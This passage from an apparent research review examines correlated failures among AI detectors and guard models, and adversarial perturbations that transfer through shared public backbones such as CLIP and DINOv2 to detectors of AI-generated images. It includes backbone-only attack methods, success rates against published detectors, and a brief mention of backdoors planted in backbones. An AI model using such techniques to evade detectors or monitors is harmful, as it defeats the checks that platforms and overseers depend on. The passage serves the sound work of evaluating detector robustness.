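By contrast, changing the model family lowered the correlation but barely changed false agreement. With mass-mean probes, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families, while false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With logistic probes, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

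The rise came from two models that were less accurate than average. Two of the five families had only one model each, so these models appeared only in cross-family pairs. Without them, logistic probes gave 8.4% false agreement both within and across families, while false agreement between mass-mean probes still fell from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them. When Gorbett and colleagues compared only models of similar size, they could no longer clearly distinguish the correlations within families from those across families, though they had few such pairs.

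Choosing a second model from a different family lowered the rate of shared mistakes by at most about one percentage point on average, while the rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. Model family is therefore a weak guide for an operator choosing a second model.

These probes wrongly accepted about a fifth of false claims, a high miss rate for a detector. Lowering the correlation r from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts the joint miss rate by about 16% at a miss rate of 20%, and by 27% at a miss rate of 1%. Good detectors could therefore gain somewhat more from diversity than these models did, if diversity lowers their correlation by as much.

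### What two agreeing models hide

Calculating a joint miss rate requires labels showing which items are unwanted. Without them, a platform whose two detectors both pass an upload can't tell whether both are right or both are wrong. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove, without any labels, that some shared errors exist.

Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". Exactly one of the two is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and a person can tell this without doing the arithmetic. If two models both accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake. The share of pairs on which this happens, called the consistency floor, is a lower bound on false agreement.

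Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In six of those cases, both models also accept the true claim, so the check finds six errors. In the other four, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, so its answers are consistent and don't reveal the error.

The check works worst when both models reverse the pair in the same way, which Gorbett and colleagues call a shared flip. They prove that it is impossible to tell from unlabelled verdicts how common shared flips are, because swapping the labels "true" and "false" on a pair turns correct agreement into a shared flip without changing any observed verdict.

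The floor's share of false agreement depends heavily on how the model tends to answer. With default thresholds, the floor accounted for 71% to 98% of false agreement between text outputs, depending on the dataset, partly because many models tend to say yes to everything. After the researchers corrected for this tendency, the range was 30% to 78%. For probes, it was 5% to 77%. The lowest figure came from mass-mean probes on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, where 73% of false agreements were shared flips. Training a probe on both claims of each pair makes its answers more consistent, so the check misses more of its errors.

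The method doesn't carry over easily to images or speech, because a photograph has no negation. A tester could pair a photograph with an AI-edited copy, but would then already know which one is fake. Operators of image and speech detectors need labelled examples.

Gorbett and colleagues also tried to identify the false claims among those that two mass-mean probes both accepted. A classifier trained to do this reached an AUROC of 82% on the dataset it was trained on and about 64% on datasets it hadn't seen. Using both models' activations worked no better than using the better model's alone. The models' more accurate logistic probes, trained only to separate true claims from false ones, ranked the same claims better, with an AUROC of 90%.

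### Accurate models choose the same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared far more models, using published answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards. The HuggingFace data covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the data from Stanford's HELM covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For every pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

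When two models both answered a HELM question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so random choices among them would match 33% of the time. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 12.7% for random choices.

This measure is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. It doesn't count how often both are wrong, so it isn't a joint miss rate. A detector with two possible verdicts can be wrong about an item in only one way, so two detectors that are both wrong always agree, and the measure would be 100% for any pair. The study is useful for detectors mainly because it examines which kinds of models make similar mistakes.

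Kim and colleagues answered this with a regression over all pairs of models. On HuggingFace, a shared company raised agreement on errors by 6.6 percentage points and a shared base architecture by 7.6. Agreement was also 5.0 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On HELM, accuracy mattered far more than a shared company, which added about 2 points. For two models from different companies, the regression predicts 60% agreement if both have average accuracy and 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate.

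The architecture result is based on a software label, such as "LlamaForCausalLM", that specifies how to load a model. Many models with this label are fine-tuned copies of Meta's Llama, but DeepSeek's own 67-billion-parameter model has it too. Because some pairs with the same label share only a design and not weights, the 7.6 points probably understate the effect of shared weights.

Individual pairs suggest how large that effect can be. Meta's Llama 3.2 90B Vision builds on one of the company's text-only models. When both it and the closely related Llama 3.1 70B were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Another pair, from Google and the company Writer, agreed on 99.87% of their shared errors, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Developers don't always disclose what they built on, so someone who buys two products may not know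 that both use the same backbone.

In a third experiment, 20 models scored how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. The errors of two average-quality models from different companies, measured against human scores, had a correlation of about 0.65. Kim and colleagues used these scores to simulate the hiring problem that Kleinberg and Raghavan had studied in theory. They assigned a random language model to each of 20 firms, and each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants its model ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, whereas independent random rankings would have left out 0.3%. Some of these applicants were a poor fit, so not every shared rejection was a mistake. Even when more models were added, nearly all of them ranked the same large group of applicants low.

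Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that errors converge as models improve, with a measure closer to r. They started from *error consistency*. Let c be the share of items on which two models are both right or both wrong, and c₀ the share expected from their accuracies alone. Then

error consistency = (c − c₀) / (1 − c₀)

Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree in this sense on 82% of items, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. Error consistency subtracts this agreement. For two detectors with equal miss rates, tested on unwanted items, error consistency equals r. Goel and colleagues extended the measure to questions with several wrong answers, and used the probability a model gives each option instead of only its top choice. They call the result chance-adjusted probabilistic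 agreement (CAPA).

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA, a measure of how much models' mistakes overlap, to 130 models on two sets of difficult questions, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. Mistakes overlapped more among more accurate models. Shared developers can't explain this, since models from the same developer weren't compared. Question difficulty doesn't explain much of it either, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. A preliminary analysis suggested that even switching from the usual transformer to Mamba, a quite different architecture, may not be enough to make a model's errors different. Goel and colleagues leave the cause open.

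If detectors behave the same way, better backbones would reduce misses but make the remaining ones overlap more. Suppose two detectors improve from missing 10% of fakes to missing 5%, while r rises from 0.26 to 0.5. The upgrade is still worth making, because the share of fakes that both miss falls from 3.3% to 2.6%. But the second detector now catches just under half of the fakes the first one misses, down from two thirds.

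The models in these two studies came out by early 2025. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models from 20 providers, including much newer ones, and looked for a better predictor of shared errors than origin. They collected repeated answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much a compression program could shrink two models' answers when compressing them together. Answers with similar wording and structure shrink more. To remove the effect of length and of which characters occur, they repeated the measurement with the bytes shuffled and subtracted what this predicted from the original measurement.

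Pairs whose answers differed more on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. The average rank correlation was −0.22, with accuracy and similarity of meaning held fixed. This weak correlation shrank to between −0.11 and −0.13 when Tieman and Markou used stronger models to measure meaning. Still, groups of five models chosen for diversity on this measure gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions under majority vote, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. The method needs generated text, so a builder can't use it directly on an image detector that returns a score. But like the work of Gorbett and colleagues, it suggests testing how models behave before assuming that models with different names make different errors.

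### When sharing a backbone did not make failures more alike

The 2021 warning that foundation models pass their defects to everything built on them led to an early experimental test. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposed the *component-sharing hypothesis*, which says that systems sharing components, such as training data or a pretrained model, will more often fail the same people. The paper measured this by dividing the observed rate at which all systems fail together by the product of their separate failure rates. A ratio of 1 means the systems fail together as often as they would if their failures were independent. For two detectors that each miss 10% of fakes, and whose misses correlate at r = 0.26, the ratio would be 3.3.

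The first experiment tested the effect of shared training data. It used German credit records and US census data to train simple models for two or three related predictions, such as whether a person has a job and whether that person has health insurance. The models learned either from the same sample of people or from separate samples of the same size. With some exceptions, models trained on the same sample generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples. Their individual error rates were nearly identical, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the difference.

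The results for shared backbones were mixed. For images, Bommasani and colleagues used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and trained one model to recognise earrings and another to recognise necklaces. They trained each pair in three ways: with a linear head on frozen CLIP, by fine-tuning CLIP, and from scratch using a network of the same design. The models trained from scratch had the most similar failures, followed by frozen CLIP and then fine-tuned CLIP. The hypothesis predicts that models trained from scratch should have the least similar failures, because they share no pretrained weights.

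Bommasani and colleagues suspect that shared training data was responsible. The networks trained from scratch used only CelebA and may all have picked up its quirks, whereas CLIP had already been trained on a much larger collection. Fake-image detectors could show the same pattern. If two networks like the GAN-trained detector that Ojha and colleagues tested were trained separately on the same images, both would probably miss nearly all fakes from a latent diffusion model, even without a shared backbone.

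For text, the researchers adapted Facebook's language model RoBERTa to four datasets: film reviews, news articles, questions from Yahoo, and forum posts that may contain hate speech. They again compared a linear head on the frozen model with full fine-tuning, and added BitFit, which trains only the bias terms. The frozen backbone gave the most similar failures. BitFit and full fine-tuning were about equal in how similar their failures were, although BitFit leaves 99.92% of the backbone's parameters unchanged. The number of parameters two systems share is evidently a poor measure of how similarly they fail.

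With both CLIP and RoBERTa, failures overlapped more when the backbone stayed frozen than when all of it was fine-tuned. This fits the idea that fine-tuning gives each builder a somewhat different feature extractor. But the experiments varied how a backbone was adapted and, for images, whether one was used at all. They did not compare two models on the same backbone with two models on different backbones, which is the choice detector builders face.

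The models also performed different tasks. The image experiment tested whether errors about a person's earrings coincided with errors about their necklace, which is quite different from testing whether two detectors miss the same fake. In the text experiment, the four datasets had no texts in common, so Bommasani and colleagues could only compare groups of texts that mentioned women, men or neither.

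### Separating the backbone from data and ability

Later studies support a weaker version of the hypothesis. Related models make the same mistakes more often than unrelated ones, but unrelated models also share many of their mistakes. The leaderboard figures below are the regression's predictions for models of average accuracy.

| Study | Measure | Expected by chance | Unrelated models | Related models | Relation |
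|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues, mass-mean probes | error correlation | 0 | 0.26 | 0.36 | same family |
| Gorbett and colleagues, logistic probes | error correlation | 0 | 0.35 | 0.42 | same family |
| Kim and colleagues, HuggingFace | same wrong answer | 12.7% | 39.8% | 47.4% | same architecture |
| Kim and colleagues, HELM | same wrong answer | 33.3% | 60.2% | 62.3% | same company |

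In each row, the unrelated models' overlap beyond chance is between 72% and 93% of the related models' overlap. Some of this comes from the questions. The chance figures for the leaderboards assume that all wrong answers are equally likely, but a question with one very plausible wrong answer will lead unrelated models to the same mistake. Knight and Leveson found a similar problem in programs that students had written separately, which still failed on the same inputs.

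Two detectors built on the same frozen copy of CLIP are more alike than two models from one family, which usually differ in size or version and have separate weights. A shared backbone could therefore account for more than the remaining 7% to 28% in detectors, and the correlation between such detectors could exceed 0.36. However, models from one family often learn from similar data, so even the modest increase within families may not come from their shared design.

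Gorbett and colleagues tested whether probes make the same mistakes because they are trained on the same labelled examples. When they trained the two probes in a pair on separate halves of the data, the error correlation fell by 0.043 for logistic probes and didn't fall for mass-mean probes. False agreement stayed about the same. Shared training examples therefore explain little of the overlap in errors in that experiment, leaving the models' pretraining and the difficulty of the claims as possible causes.

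None of these studies tested detectors of generated images or cloned speech. Gorbett and colleagues studied claim checking. Goel and colleagues mostly studied question answering, as did Tieman and Markou. Kim and colleagues studied question answering and résumé scoring. Bommasani and colleagues did include a detector, a hate-speech classifier, but compared it only with classifiers for other tasks. Guard models would be a closer test because several can judge the same prompts.

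To isolate the backbone's effect, researchers would have to train several detectors on the same data to catch the same kind of fake. Some pairs of detectors would share a frozen backbone and others would use two different ones, and all the detectors would need similar miss rates. The researchers would then compare r between the two groups of pairs. Repeating this with separate training sets would show how much the data contributes.

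## How a perturbation made on the backbone carries over to a detector

An attacker with a copy of the public backbone can search for small changes to an input that disturb the backbone's features, and so does not need to wait for detectors to make the same mistake by chance.

### What a shift in the features does to a score

Suppose a perturbation turns an image x into x′ and moves its features from f(x) to f(x) + d. The shift d depends on the image, the perturbation and the backbone, but not on the head, so it is the same in every detector that leaves the backbone unchanged. It changes the score of a linear head with weights w by w·d, before σ maps that score to between 0 and 1. How similarly two detectors react therefore depends on how closely their weights point in the same direction, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if the weights point the same way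 and 0 if they are perpendicular.

Suppose two heads have weights w₁ and w₂, each of length 1, with a cosine of 0.8 between them. The smallest feature shift that lowers the first score by 1 is d = −w₁, which lowers the second score by w₂·w₁ = 0.8. A fake that scored 0.7 above both detectors' thresholds now gets past both. One that scored 0.9 above both gets past only the first, but a shift 13% longer would get it past the second too.

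A random shift of the same length barely changes the score. UnivFD's head takes 768 features as input, so a random shift of length 1 typically moves the score up or down by 1/√768, or about 0.036. The transferred shift moves it 22 times as far. Even if the two heads had a cosine similarity of only 0.2, the transferred shift would lower the second score by more than five times the typical effect of a random shift.

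In a real attack, the attacker controls the pixels and not the features, so a pixel change that produces the intended shift usually also moves the features in directions that don't affect the first head's score but may affect the second's. If this side effect has length 5 and a random direction, it typically changes the second score by about 0.11, so that score falls by roughly 0.7 to 0.9 instead of exactly 0.8. For a head with several layers, the same reasoning holds approximately for small shifts, with the head's gradient at f(x) in place of w.

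An attacker without access to the classification head can still push the backbone's features as far as possible from their original values. This is often enough against a classifier with many classes, because most directions lead towards some wrong class. If the shift is large enough to swamp the original scores and rank the classes at random, the correct class still comes first 1% of the time with 100 classes and 10% of the time with 10. A detector that chooses between real and fake would still be right half the time, because half of all directions make a fake look even more fake.

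In *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023), Zhou, Hu and colleagues present AdvEncoder, an attack on pretrained image backbones. They found that even a large shift may only move an image within its own class. High success rates against classifiers with many classes therefore don't establish that the same attack would defeat a real-or-fake detector. The attacker also needs the shift to be in the right direction, and can try to find that direction by training a head on real and generated images and hoping that it resembles the detector's hidden one.

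### Why perturbations transfer between models

The older explanations of transfer deal with models that people trained separately. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out how much of an attack's effect carries over from a surrogate to a target with two classes. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss, which is the direction in pixel space that raises the loss fastest, and let ĝ be the surrogate's gradient. A perturbation of length ε that follows ĝ raises the target's loss by about

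ε · ‖g‖ · cos(ĝ, g)

A white-box attack would move in the direction of g and raise the loss by ε · ‖g‖. The cosine is therefore the fraction of this increase that transfers, as in the example with two heads. The formula is a linear approximation of the loss, which works for small perturbations and smooth models.

It also separates two possible reasons for a high success rate. The surrogate may closely resemble the target, or the target may have such a large gradient that even a poorly aligned perturbation works. In experiments on handwritten digits and Android malware, Demontis and colleagues found that both mattered. Simpler surrogates also tended to produce perturbations that transferred better, because their loss varies less from one training set to another.

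A shared backbone can align the gradients of two detectors even when their heads look different. Suppose two heads each read the same two features, one with weights (0.6, 0.8) and the other with (0.6, −0.8). The cosine between these weights is −0.28, so the heads seem to have little in common. Now suppose the backbone is oversensitive, and a given change in the pixels moves the first feature ten times as far as the second. In pixel space, the gradients become proportional to (6, 0.8) and (6, −0.8), and their cosine rises to 0.97. Almost any perturbation that works against one detector now works against the other. This depends on both heads giving the sensitive feature the same sign, which is likely if they learned to detect the same kind of fake. If the signs were opposite, the same perturbation would move their scores in opposite directions.

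Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that separately trained models learn the same fragile patterns from their data, which would explain why their gradients line up. With labels y of +1 and −1, they call a feature φ useful if y·φ(x) is above zero on average, meaning that the feature tends to agree with the label. A useful feature is *non-robust* if small worst-case changes to the inputs can push that average below zero. Ordinary training rewards accuracy, so a model picks up non-robust features along with robust ones, and a perturbation that reverses the non-robust features can mislead any model that relies on them.

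To test this, they took the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset and chose a new class for each at random. They perturbed each picture until a standard model assigned it to the new class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the results look like slightly noisy pictures with the wrong labels. Yet a new model trained only on these pictures did well on the original test images. The perturbations must have contained patterns that help to classify ordinary photographs, although people can't see them.

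The experiment shows that non-robust features can cause adversarial vulnerability, but Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that there may be other causes, and cite adversarial examples that don't exploit such features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) later argued that robust and non-robust features are related, and used this relationship to build perturbations that steer other models towards a chosen wrong class.

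In newer tests, whether a perturbation transfers between separately trained models depends heavily on the pair, which suggests that such models don't generally learn the same fragile patterns. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) made perturbations on each of a set of public image backbones and tried them on the others. Transfer between different backbones was rare and followed no clear pattern, even though nearly all the models were trained on the same ImageNet pictures. It was more likely between two sizes of one model family, but still often failed.

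Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, found much more transfer with an attack that tries to make a classifier output a class the attacker chooses. They made perturbations on four backbones and tested them on others trained with different methods. Excluding each attack's success on its own backbone, average success rates ranged from 56% to 81%, and rates for individual pairs of backbones ranged from 4% to nearly 100%. All the backbones were ResNet-18 networks, a small, older design, trained on CIFAR-10, so they had more in common than most public models do.

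The pretraining task seems to affect transfer more than the network's design does. In *As Firm As Their Foundations*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024) made perturbations on two versions of CLIP, one a transformer and the other a convolutional network. The convolutional version's perturbations did more damage to two image-segmentation systems, even though both were built on the transformer version. One system's score for matching the correct regions fell from 46.9 to 6.3 with the convolutional version's perturbations and to 8.3 with the transformer's. Perturbations made on models with the same network design but trained to classify images transferred much less well. Hu and colleagues suggest that CLIP's training, which matches images with text, gives different CLIP models similar non-robust features.

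This means swapping one CLIP model for another may protect a detector less than the difference in architecture suggests, while switching to a model trained on a different task may protect it more. It also means the attacker's best surrogate is usually the target's own backbone.

### What the backbone alone is worth to an attacker

Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, measured how much less effective an attack is when the attacker knows the target's backbone but not the rest of the target. They built 352 image classifiers from 21 public backbones and trained each classifier on one of four datasets: CIFAR-10, the similar CIFAR-100, pet photographs, or flower photographs. They froze the backbone in some classifiers and trained all its weights in others, and they used heads with either one layer or three.

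Arakelyan and colleagues then tested each classifier against perturbations made on the other classifiers with the same backbone, called surrogates, which gave about 20,000 comparisons. A surrogate might match its target in every respect, or differ in its dataset, the depth of its head, or whether its builder had trained the whole backbone. They compared these cases to find which wrong guess about the target most reduced the attack's success.

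Attack success fell most when the attacker didn't know whether the target's backbone was frozen or fully fine-tuned. Not knowing the dataset mattered less, and not knowing the depth of the head mattered least. Attacks on frozen-backbone targets came close to white-box success, while attacks on fully fine-tuned targets did much worse, almost regardless of what else the attacker knew. Adding layers to the head of a detector with a frozen backbone therefore gives little protection, even if the attacker doesn't know about them.

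The second attack used no head; it only pushed an image's features away from their original position in the public backbone. It was more effective than nearly all the surrogates and almost as effective as white-box attacks. In a further test with one backbone, it did at least as well as attacks made on models that shared the targets' backbone, dataset and training recipe except for batch size.

An attacker could do better with less information, likely because a surrogate's head aims the perturbation at features that matter for its own task, which may not be the ones the target uses. Pushing all the features away avoids that mistake. All four tasks had at least 10 classes, so nearly any large shift led to some wrong answer. An attacker wouldn't have that advantage against a detector with two classes, which the experiment didn't test.

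The comparison with black-box attacks is also weaker than it looks, because the black-box method could query the target only 10 times per image. Arakelyan and colleagues call this a sizeable budget and describe the backbone attack as much stronger than a strong black-box method, but their review of earlier work puts the usual need at 1,000 to 100,000 queries. The result is relevant to a platform that limits how often a user can submit the same image, but it is weak evidence about how the two attacks compare when the attacker can keep trying.

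The success measure counts every attacked image that the target misclassifies, including those it would have got wrong anyway. This inflates the figures for weak classifiers. Average transfer success per backbone ranged from 48% to 90% on CIFAR-10 and from 64% to 99% on CIFAR-100, but only from 25% to 50% on flowers. The highest CIFAR figures came from backbones pretrained to colour greyscale pictures, an early method that may simply have produced poor classifiers. The backbones tested did not include CLIP or the later DINO models that most current image detectors rely on.

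### Attacks that ignore the downstream task

Several other groups attacked backbones without knowing what tasks the systems built on them would perform. Those systems range from classifiers to systems that answer questions about videos, which makes it possible to see when the head weakens the attack.

AdvEncoder, the attack by Zhou and colleagues, uses one perturbation for every image, either a faint pattern over the whole picture or a small visible patch. They tested both on backbones from 14 self-supervised training methods, which use unlabelled images. The classifiers on top recognised objects, animals or traffic signs. The average success rate ranged from 61% to 88% across backbones for the faint pattern, and from 78% to 95% for the patch. The attack also reduced the precision of image search, from 63–81% to 22–25% on one dataset.

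In their plots, the perturbed images cluster together in feature space, far from all the unperturbed ones. A two-class detector would therefore give nearly all of them the same label, classifying almost every perturbed fake as real if the cluster lies on the "real" side of the head's boundary and almost none if it lies on the "fake" side.

Hu and colleagues attacked more than 20 published systems built on CLIP that outline objects in a picture, locate them with boxes, write captions or answer questions. The attack disturbs CLIP's internal description of every part of the image, since the attacker doesn't know which part the target will use. Under the best attack, object detectors kept on average 29% of their normal performance on kinds of objects that had appeared in their training, and 14% on kinds that had not. The larger drop makes sense because the detectors depend entirely on CLIP for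 objects they weren't trained on.

Question answering held up better, at 67% of normal performance. Hu and colleagues suspect that these systems often guess the answer from the wording of the question and so rely less on the image. A detector that also used information from outside the backbone might be harder to fool for the same reason.

Pulfer and colleagues compared attacks on the backbone alone with attacks made through a particular head. A classifier with a small DINOv2 backbone was right on 96.3% of unperturbed images. A perturbation made through the head of a segmentation system that shared the backbone reduced this to 40.6%. Perturbations made on the backbone alone reduced it to between 0.1% and 7.9%, depending on which of the backbone's outputs they disturbed. They also damaged segmentation nearly as much as an attack made specifically for it. This agrees with the calculation for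 linear heads, where an attack through one head pushes the features in directions that this head uses, and another task's head may give those directions little weight.

Pulfer and colleagues add that their attack doesn't withstand changes such as resizing or flipping the image. Platforms often resize uploads, so an attack that works on the original file may fail after posting. Hu and colleagues made their perturbations work at several image sizes, which considerably increased the damage.

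Video models have the same weakness. In *From Pretrain to Pain*, Lu, Yu and colleagues attacked systems that find when an action happens in a video. Three of these systems used a frozen VideoMAE, a public video backbone, and their scores on a standard benchmark fell from about 50 out of 100 to below 1 under the strongest attacks. The attack was much less effective against a system that answers questions using a video backbone and a language model, where it reversed 42% of correct answers on average across 20 tasks.

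In one test, perturbations made on SigLIP, a public relative of CLIP, also reversed 49% of the correct answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave about actions in videos, and 33% of those from OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. This test allowed larger changes to the videos than the others did. The companies don't publish these models' internal design, so it is unclear whether the attack exploited shared components or only similar features.

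### Steering the features towards a chosen image

All these attacks push the features away from where they started, which leaves the direction partly to chance. In the targeted attack by Lei and colleagues, the attacker instead picks a reference image and perturbs other images until the backbone gives them nearly the same features as the reference. A head on the frozen backbone must then give them nearly the same scores. If the two images' features differ by a vector of length η, and a linear head has weights of length 1, their scores differ by at most η.

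The attacker therefore doesn't need to know which classes the head distinguishes. Lei and colleagues tested this on 10 self-supervised training methods and three 10-class datasets. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave the perturbed image the same class as the reference image. The average success rate was at least 89% in eight of nine combinations of the attacker's and the target's data, and 61% in the ninth. When the backbone was a version of CLIP, the rate was between 68% and 100%.

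This attack is more worrying for a two-class detector than one that only pushes the features away. If the reference image is a photograph that the detector accepts, a fake with nearly the same features will pass too, whatever head the detector uses. Matching the features that closely is difficult because the fake has to keep looking like itself. The classifiers in this experiment handled small images from a few easily distinguished classes, and most used ResNet-18, so the rates may not carry over to the much larger backbones in current detectors.

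### What fine-tuning changes

The derivation so far assumes that the attacker and the detector use the same f. Fine-tuning changes the detector's f to f′, so a perturbation that shifts the public model's features by d may shift the detector's features by a different amount and in a different direction.

Lu and colleagues describe this mathematically. A backbone is a chain of m blocks, and its overall response to a small change in the input is the product of the blocks' separate responses, A₁ to Aₘ. Fine-tuning adds a correction Bᵢ to each block, so the surrogate and the target differ by

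(A₁ + B₁) ⋯ (Aₘ + Bₘ) − A₁ ⋯ Aₘ

Small corrections can accumulate. If each of 24 blocks multiplied its input by a number, and fine-tuning raised every number by 1%, the product would rise by 27%. With a frozen backbone, all the corrections are zero and only the heads differ.

The amount of fine-tuning should therefore matter, and Pulfer and colleagues tested this. They made perturbations on three public backbones, then applied the perturbations to ImageNet classifiers that used each backbone frozen, adapted with LoRA, or fully fine-tuned. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy under attack, so low figures mean the attack worked.

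| Backbone | Frozen | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

LoRA offered almost no protection, and a detector adapted with it behaved much like the public backbone under this attack. Full fine-tuning made the attack largely ineffective. The LoRA result matters more for detectors because FOX and the winner of the 2026 deepfake contest both adapt DINOv3 with LoRA.

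The video experiments gave a similar result. Lu and colleagues attacked the three systems with a frozen backbone and also AdaTAD, which adapts VideoMAE by training only a small number of parameters, as LoRA does. Under the strongest attack, AdaTAD's score fell from 53.2 to 3.1, and it did only slightly better than the frozen systems. Simpler attacks lowered its score to about 20 and the others' scores to 7 or 8.

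Two other groups found that their attacks survived even full fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned backbones on four datasets and report that AdvEncoder still worked very well. They designed the attack to push images further away because they had noticed that fine-tuning can move the boundaries between classes, so that a mildly perturbed image falls back into its correct class. Lei and colleagues trained the backbone together with the head and still reached average success rates of 84% to 100%, depending on the backbone. They attribute this to the backbone having already nearly converged, so that its weights hardly changed.

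That may also explain the disagreement with Pulfer and colleagues. They fine-tuned on ImageNet, which has over a million labelled images, whereas Lei and colleagues used STL10, which has 5,000 labelled training images similar to the backbone's pretraining data. More training on less similar data should change the weights more. But none of these studies reports how much the weights changed, and the attacks differ in other ways. For example, AdvEncoder makes larger changes to the pixels than the attack by Pulfer and colleagues does.

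A detector described as "fully fine-tuned" may therefore still share its backbone's weaknesses. A detector trained briefly on a small set of fakes could remain close to the public model even if its builder let every weight change.

### Flaws that someone plants in a backbone

The weaknesses described so far arise in ordinary training, and anyone with the weights can search for them. Someone who controls a backbone before its release, or part of its training data, could also plant a flaw. Zhou and colleagues mention backdoors and poisoned training data among the known threats to pretrained backbones. A backbone with a planted flaw might produce the same features, such as those of an ordinary photograph, for every image containing a secret mark. Detectors would inherit this flaw in the same way as a natural one, since a head on a frozen backbone can use only the features it receives. But the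 person who planted it wouldn't have to compute a new perturbation for each fake, and builders who tested their detectors only on images without the mark wouldn't notice the flaw.

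## Experiments on detectors of AI-generated images that share a backbone

Researchers had tested most of these backbone attacks on classifiers with many classes, not on detectors that choose between real and fake. Two later studies attacked such detectors through their public backbones. Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026), in *Backbone is All You Need*, built their own detectors and varied what the attacker knew about them. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Anti-forensics Attack against Image Forgery Detection via Multi-modal Guidance*, attacked six detectors that other groups had published.

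### A known backbone with a hidden head

Musso and colleagues put a two-layer head on each of three frozen public backbones: CLIP, DINOv2 and Swin (a transformer usually trained on labelled photographs). They trained the heads on 10,000 photographs and 10,000 images from a latent diffusion model. The test set had 1,000 other photographs and 9,000 images from nine generators, including Midjourney, DALL-E 3 and Adobe Firefly.

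The attacker trains a substitute head on the public backbone, then perturbs an image so that its features move towards the class the attacker wants the detector to output. For comparison, the researchers ran a white-box attack that used the complete detector.

| Backbone | AUROC before the attack | Success knowing only the backbone | Success of the white-box attack | AUROC after the backbone-only attack |
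|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 88% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Swin | 79% | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| DINOv2 | 83% | 56% | 62% | 49% |

Hiding the head gave the CLIP and Swin detectors almost no protection.

The DINOv2 detector held up better, and hiding its head made little difference, since the white-box attack did only six points better. Musso and colleagues credit DINOv2's training, which they think makes its features more stable. They may be overstating that stability, since Pulfer and colleagues had disrupted DINOv2's features enough to almost completely defeat a classifier on a small DINOv2 backbone. The 62% came from one standard method, and a better white-box attack might achieve more.

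In these tests, the attacker trained the substitute head on the detector's own training images, with the same augmentation (random changes such as cropping and blurring). In further tests on the CLIP detector, the attacker lacked some of this knowledge.

| Difference between the attacker's set-up and the detector's | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Detector's head has one layer | 98.1% |
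| Detector's head has three layers | 99.0% |
| Augmentation unknown | 98.5% |
| Attacker has only 200 of the training images | 98.5% |
| Only 200 images, and augmentation unknown | 96.0% |
| Different training data | 85.0% |
| Different training data, and augmentation unknown | 70.0% |

The attacker needed very little data, which suggests that the direction separating real from fake images in CLIP's features is easy to find. Using different data from the detector's mattered more than using less of it, probably because a head trained on other fakes weights the features somewhat differently. The last row, at 70%, is closest to the case of an outsider who knows nothing about a platform's training set. But many builders train on the same public collections of fakes, so an outsider could also guess the data correctly.

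Even without an attack, the detectors were mediocre, with AUROCs of 79% to 88%, compared with 97.4% for FOX on generators it wasn't trained on. A weak detector probably scores many fakes only just above its threshold, so an attack can easily push those scores below it.

### Six published detectors attacked through CLIP

Li and colleagues used six finished detectors, most of which performed much better. Five use UnivFD's backbone, CLIP ViT-L/14, and the sixth, AIDE, uses a convolutional CLIP model from the open-source project OpenCLIP. The attack relies on CLIP's ability to compare pictures with text. It perturbs an image so that the image's features move closer to descriptions of genuine photographs and away from descriptions of fakes. The attacker needs no labelled images and never queries the detector.

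The table shows the share of fakes that each detector caught, sorted from highest to lowest by the share caught before the attack. SIDA appears twice because the researchers tested it on fully generated images and on photographs edited with AI.

| Detector | Before the attack | Perturbation at half strength | Perturbation at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIDA, generated images | 99.5% | 47.0% | 26.5% |
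| FakeVLM | 99.3% | 55.6% | 37.6% |
| AIDE | 96.5% | 31.6% | 14.2% |
| SIDA, edited photographs | 93.7% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| Effort | 90.8% | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| LEGION | 74.7% | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| Forensics Adapter | 62.5% | 5.5% | 5.6% |

These accuracies also imply a minimum attack success rate. AIDE caught 96.5% of fakes before the attack and 14.2% after it, so the attack must have made it miss at least 85% of the fakes it had caught before. For FakeVLM, the minimum is 62%.

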